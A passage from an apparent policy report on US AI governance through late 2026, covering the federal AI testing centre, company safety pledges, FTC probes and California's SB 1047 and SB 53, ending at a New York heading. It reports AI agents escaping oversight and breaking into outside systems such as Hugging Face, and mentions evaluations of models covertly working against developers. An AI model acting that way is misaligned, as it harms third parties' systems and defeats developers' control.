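The centre seems to have stopped releasing its own assessments of American models, but it still published advice to companies and at least one report on a Chinese model. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) was therefore too broad when it described the centre in November as having stopped publishing its research. The centre's work on China may also have shrunk. Khanna cited reporting that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on censorship and propaganda, which the administration's own plan had asked for.

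### CAISSI and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre was using its new name within about two weeks. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one followed a government-wide change of vocabulary and does not seem to have brought a new mission.

Who directed the centre mattered more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The leaders named in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* came from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, with none from Commerce.

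Eight days later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men six months earlier, around the time Commerce replaced Burns, to help manage the centre. The sources were an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce official.

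The Associated Press report of 8 November relied on two unnamed former officials, who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House responded with a general statement that didn't address specific questions about the centre.

The accounts four anonymous people gave to two news organisations make it likely that some such arrangement exists, but they don't establish its terms, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worried that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. Officials ignored the centre's results in June, so it might gain from access to the science adviser, but outsiders would then have less reason to trust what it published.

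### The bills to codify the centre

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in statute. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

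An authorisation permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on hiring technical experts, then withdrew both, saying nobody could yet know the right numbers. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, attributes the $20 million to a House rule that bars bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and reports that this was the ceiling for the centre.

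Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026 with one more senator from each party. According to MeriTalk, the bill's other provisions include prize competitions, public datasets, wider authority to hire AI experts, and standards work with allied countries. MeriTalk's summary gives no funding figure for the centre. The Senate commerce committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it never became law.

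The administration supports codification, at least in public. Kratsios told the House science committee in early 2026 that it was an important part of Trump's AI agenda, and in July he told the same committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026, and neither seems to have reached a floor vote. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unless the outgoing Congress passes the bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. With unanimous committee support and a willing White House, the idea has a fair chance next year. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of AI bills generally as uncertain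 under divided government.

### The British comparison

The UK's institute has no statutory basis either. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the American one, inside the science and technology department. Labour, which took power in July 2024, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work towards security and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Four months later Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name as well.

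After that the two diverged. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two comparisons are consistent if Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press didn't, in which case both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

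Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart can compel companies, but the British one has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by the British testers but none found by the Americans. This suggests that the British institute has more influence, though the American centre may have passed on findings that the companies didn't publish. The comparison also comes from a single article, in a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports AI safety work.

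Labour wanted to keep the British institute it inherited, so the change of government didn't test it in the way that Trump's return tested the American one. The British case shows that an office without a statute can keep its funding and standing while the people in charge value it, but not how it would do under a prime minister who had campaigned against it.

### Would a statute have prevented the changes?

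| Change in the US | What a statute could have done |
|---|---|
| New names and mission | Fixed the legal name and listed tasks that the secretary could not drop, though not which tasks came first |
| Flat funding | Authorised more, while leaving the actual sum to the yearly appropriations |
| Replacement of Burns | Very little, unless it limited the secretary's power to choose and dismiss the director |
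| Deleted page on the agreements | Required Commerce to keep a public list of them |
| Halt to assessments | Required publication by set dates, with secret material held back |
| Staff reporting to the White House | Very little, since officials can consult the White House under almost any statute |

Even the first row is weaker than it looks. Congress set the Department of Defense's name in statute, but in September 2025 Trump ordered the department to use "Department of War" as a second title.

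A bill's wording would matter most for the publication duties. Khanna could only ask Lutnick why the reports had stopped. If a statute had set a deadline, Lutnick would have been breaking the law, and an inspector general or a committee could have said so. Agencies do miss statutory deadlines, often for years, so a deadline would have put more pressure on Lutnick to publish without guaranteeing that he did.

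A statute would mainly have protected the centre against closure, and nobody in the Trump administration appears to have tried to close it. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would stop a hostile administration from abolishing it and might help it attract talent. That seems right, and it could matter a lot under a later president. But the damage so far has come from decisions about appointments, budgets and what the centre may publish, and a short founding statute would leave most of those decisions to the commerce secretary.

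A statute also preserves whichever version of an office exists when Congress acts. If the Senate's 2024 bill had passed, it would have codified the office while it was still the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick would have needed Congress to change its legal name or drop its listed duties. H.R. 9363 would codify the office after the renaming, with "security" in its title. The 2025 dilution may have made codification easier and contributed to the unanimous vote, because Republicans who would have opposed a Biden safety institute could support this one.

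Neither bill would make companies submit their models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that under the House bill the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". The newer American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to submit covered models for a 30-day review by the NSA before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before deploying a model.

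## Company safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

Much of what AI companies do about safety began voluntarily, like the testing agreements. Companies made three joint pledges to governments between July 2023 and September 2026, and the leading developers also published their own safety frameworks.

| Pledge | Who made it | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models for dangerous behaviour, protect weights, report on capabilities and limits | Nobody |
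| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and hold back any model whose severe risks the company can't reduce enough | Nobody, though outsiders can see whether a framework exists |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each developer separately | Varies, but usually safeguards that tighten as models become more capable | The company |
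| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023. They negotiated in private, so outsiders can only roughly estimate how long the process took, based on Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with the heads of four AI companies at the White House eleven weeks earlier. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

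The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would guard unreleased weights, reward people who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-made audio and images. They would also report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, and research harms to society. The eighth commitment was to support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, which was close to what many of them already hoped to sell.

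The commitments' scope and duration limited how much they bound companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models for a year or more without the commitments applying to any of them. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

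The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments and didn't ask the companies to report on their progress.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence on each indicator for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people guessing would agree about half the time on yes-or-no items with a fairly even split. The full team settled the disagreements by discussion.

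The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The forum may help its members keep their promises, but they are also the biggest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most reason to publish them. The study can't separate the two explanations.

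Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the company scores, because the other two companies can't have met more than one indicator each. Rewards for reporting flaws had the second lowest average, at 34%. That is harder to excuse, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

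Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their weight security secret. High scores can also mislead. Watermarking and provenance averaged 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models passed by default. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because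 of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also couldn't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which is ordinary marketing, and many would have tested their models without being asked.

Later scorecards measured different things, so they can't show a trend. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on their overall safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. None got better than a D for its plans to keep control of human-level systems. The ranking resembles the one Wang and colleagues found, but the institute asked the harder question of whether the practices were adequate.

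### Never revoked, and never enforced

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the 2023 commitments, which only the companies could withdraw, stayed in place. Wang and colleagues note that they "were not undone". But their evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so their scores cover only how companies behaved under the Biden administration, which had asked for the pledges.

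Some of the pledged practices have clearly lasted. Sharing information with government was among the rarest practices in the study, but by May 2026 five developers had testing agreements with the Commerce Department. Several companies still attach provenance labels to AI-made images under an industry standard. Both practices had support beyond the pledges, since a government office wanted the access and a standards body maintained the labels. Weight security had little publicly visible support of this kind, and outsiders have almost no way of knowing what companies did about it after 2024.

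It is unclear whether the 2023 pledges are still in force, because they were meant to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. A company could argue that this law ended the pledges, or that they still apply because one state's law covers only some of the same issues. No company seems to have announced either view, and nobody is asking them to.

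Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems, and also the weakest design among the six arrangements he compares. Under the accountability test he borrows, someone must be able to see what a company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. The 2023 commitments meet the first requirement unevenly and have no formal means of meeting the other two. Rost's ratings are one person's judgement, as he acknowledges, and his claim about what governs frontier AI has become weaker since California's law took effect, but his description of the pledges seems right.

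No opponent in government has challenged the 2023 commitments, probably because opponents would gain nothing by attacking promises that require so little of companies.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a little over six months after the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later.

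Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds. As written, these promises went further than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself when a model had reached one.

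The three best-known frameworks predated the promise. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. The promise therefore mattered mainly for the other signatories. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. One of them, xAI, had published only a draft, which it promised to update within three months and updated after about six. The other eight signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted.

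A 60% success rate is poor for a promise to publish a document. But because the pledge named a document and a date, outsiders could calculate the rate in an afternoon. A research team had to make 480 separate decisions to judge the 2023 commitments.

Even when a breach of a voluntary pledge is visible, nobody may have the power to act on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report on it only weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The dispute ended there because the British government, which had announced the pledge, had no power to rule on it.

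### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic's original policy tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. The company promised that if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause training or hold back the model until it could. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Under it, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it believed both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that it clearly led its competitors.

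In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published roadmap of safety goals. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It added that one company could not manage some of the strongest safeguards, particularly those against theft by hostile states, and that the regulation it had hoped for in 2023 hadn't arrived.

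Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he welcomed the extra transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to keep going, and the new version leaves out that case. Anthropic's defenders could answer that nobody should have relied on the old promise, and that dropping it openly was more honest than breaking it later. Both points seem fair to weigh against the fact that the company never publicly had to choose between the promise and a major release.

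The revision is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic made in Seoul. Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for close competition. Anthropic may be able to reconcile the two texts because it sets its own thresholds, but no one has the authority to make it explain how.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of risks tracked under the framework, leaving it to usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained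 that the company had also quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 version included a similar condition. The company argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

By early 2026, all three leading developers had made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals did. Revisions don't always weaken a framework. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list.

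In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the whole industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). This is consistent with the February revision, since a joint slowdown wouldn't hand the lead to a competitor. But a joint slowdown has a legal problem, as Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

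Companies can also hold back without having promised to. Keith also reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns. The delay may have reduced risk more than any of the pledges did, but nobody can count on OpenAI to do the same next time.

### The accord of September 2026

Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "super intelligence" safety accord with Trump after a meeting at the White House. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document with signatures on one page.

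Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They would also have to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team would check that the controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
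3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from everyone else and make sure the company acted on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), described its commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense over time but did not say when.

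Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be specific, aimed at the right companies, and open to public verification. The accord does best at targeting the right companies. It covers six, all close to frontier development, whereas the 2023 signatories included software firms that barely trained models. But it does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which signed pledges in both 2023 and 2024.

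The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges because it names the bodies that each company must set up, but it does not say what those bodies should look for. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies are to work out standards together at regular meetings.

The accord is weakest on public verification. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the audit findings or hold back a model that fails. The accord therefore has an outside check that the earlier joint pledges lacked, but no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to deploy.

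### What the signatories have done

The signatories went 65 days without public deadlines. On 3 December 2026 they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date.

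The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. Audits are therefore due to begin before there are agreed standards for them.

OpenAI had already announced agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in November, the week California sued it. The company said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, evaluators can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

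Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish what it discovers.

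Apollo's and METR's work comes close to the outside evaluation called for in the accord, while Goodfire's looks more like research help. OpenAI seems to have given them much deeper access than outside testers usually get, and it expects reports to follow. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and what each could see, so the arrangement depends on its continued cooperation.

The companies' December deadlines have not yet passed, so the record so far consists of plans and one company's contracts. Until 31 December, outsiders cannot say that a signatory has missed a deadline.

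### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has no rule requiring AI companies to keep their pledges, so it would have to show that a broken pledge meets its general test for deception, set out in 1983. That test requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

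The FTC has applied this test to voluntary promises before. Snapchat settled a case in 2014 over its claim that messages disappeared. The FTC also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' data. The companies did not have to join these programmes, but if they told customers they had joined, that had to be true.

An AI safety pledge fits this pattern only partly. The FTC could easily pursue a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but it would find it nearly impossible to show that a company had broken a promise to "advance" safety research, as the 2023 signatories pledged to do, because almost any activity would satisfy the words. The FTC would also have to show that customers cared. A business buying a coding assistant may well choose a supplier partly for its security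 claims, but it's less obvious that a promise to pause training in a future emergency would sway it.

Breaking a promise that is still posted may be deceptive, but a company can usually avoid this by openly withdrawing the promise first. The main limit is that it can't quietly apply new terms to people who relied on the old ones. The FTC made that point in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. Anthropic announced its February revision, so a deception claim over the change itself would be weak.

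Penalties are also limited. For a first deception offence, the FTC can usually get an order governing future conduct but not a fine. Large fines come when a company breaks such an order, as when Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating one from 2012. An FTC case over an AI pledge might therefore matter most because the resulting order would make a voluntary commitment enforceable from then on.

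The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it subpoenaed both for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. As of 1 October the commission hadn't said whether it had found any violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating two of the accord's signatories while coordinating federal AI policy.

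California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than any AI statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

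An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That defence may help against the claim that OpenAI was careless, but it helps less against the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what the company said before July.

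The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so if Bonta wins on that claim alone, the court could still order OpenAI to change its testing. If he wins on deception, companies will have a reason to promise less, because the safest course under deception law is to make no specific claims about safety. The next safest is to promise only to try, as the six signatories did in December when they set the date for their board meetings.

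## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have tried to turn parts of AI companies' safety pledges into legal duties. The first and most demanding of these bills, California's SB 1047, never became law.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same compute figure as in Biden's executive order.

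Before training a model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

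From January 2026, each developer would have undergone an independent audit every year and published a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the thresholds.

The attorney general could have sued over any violation. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that just met the cost threshold, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have compared its protocol with those of developers of similarly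 powerful models, so the standard could have risen as industry practice improved.

The prospect of the bill passing set off intense lobbying by the tech industry (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). OpenAI was among the opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over a state bill. Legislators amended the bill at least six times between May and August, judging by the versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

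Despite the amendments, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the legislature did not override him. His main objection, in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

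Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. He wanted rules based on evidence and cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance as an example of the right approach.

### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group's final report, in June 2025, called for more transparency about how companies develop models and for whistleblower protections, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

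In July, Wiener added a frontier safety law to SB 53, a smaller bill of his that the state Senate had passed in May. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September and passed it a week later. The Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

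| Matter | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Fullest duties | Every covered developer | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully | None |
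| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Top penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
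| Damages | Attorney general can seek them | None provided |
| Oversight | A new board and the attorney general | The existing emergency services office and the attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | All employees and some contractors | Employees responsible for handling severe risks |

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size, yet the compute threshold is one of the few parts of the bill that SB 53 kept unchanged. SB 53 mostly removed provisions that developers had reason to fear, including the duty of care, audits and large penalties. This suggests that how heavy the duties were mattered more to the outcome than which models they covered. A defender of the governor could reply that a crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light.

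Bargaining over SB 53 continued until the last weeks. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying. A later article, Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, covered late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for the whistleblower protections. The new protections don't cover an engineer who happens to discover a danger outside their own job. California's general whistleblower law still covers such an employee for reports that the company broke SB 53, but it doesn't give them access to the new law's anonymous reporting channel.

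### What SB 53 requires

The law, in force since 1 January 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack with no human oversight.

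A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, review it yearly and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it secures model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also send the emergency services office a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

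The duty to follow the framework fills part of the gap that deception law leaves. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that any customer relied on the framework. But the developer decides what the framework promises. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore withdraw a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

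For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit would probably cost a company more than the fine.

Much of SB 53 made existing practice compulsory. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, though inconsistently. The reports on internal use and the state channel for reporting incidents were newer.

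### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The emergency services office and the attorney general are due to start producing anonymised yearly reports on 1 January 2027. Until then, there is no official count of incidents to help judge how well the reporting works.

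No penalty case under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI oversight programme in February, according to a Reuters report relayed by the blog The Criterion AI, but the investigation he confirmed then concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot. His November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older consumer and nuisance laws.

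SB 53 was tested in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California decided that the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The decision is understandable, because most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

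SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, provided the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met that condition. If the condition was met, the company would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours, so a concession made to get a law signed may have deprived the state of an early warning.

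Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reported that SB 53 also didn't cover other 2026 incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered outside organisations' systems. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. A spokesperson for the governor replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

SB 53's process for updating its definitions is fairly weak. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its thresholds by regulation, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology only recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature must pass another bill to adopt them. This protects the law from a hostile agency but makes it slow to correct.

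In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had reason to look cooperative because it had just suffered a damaging failure of this kind, and it also wanted state rules to become the model for a national standard.

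On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona (2026), *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). A new legislature would have to pass them.

A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had published its own advice on carrying out SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) call the law a "critical first step" whose main value is the evidence it produces for later policy. They want California to build its capacity to check companies' claims and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some of them have since joined Anthropic or the emergency services office, so they know the field well but aren't all independent of it.

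### New York's RAISE Act

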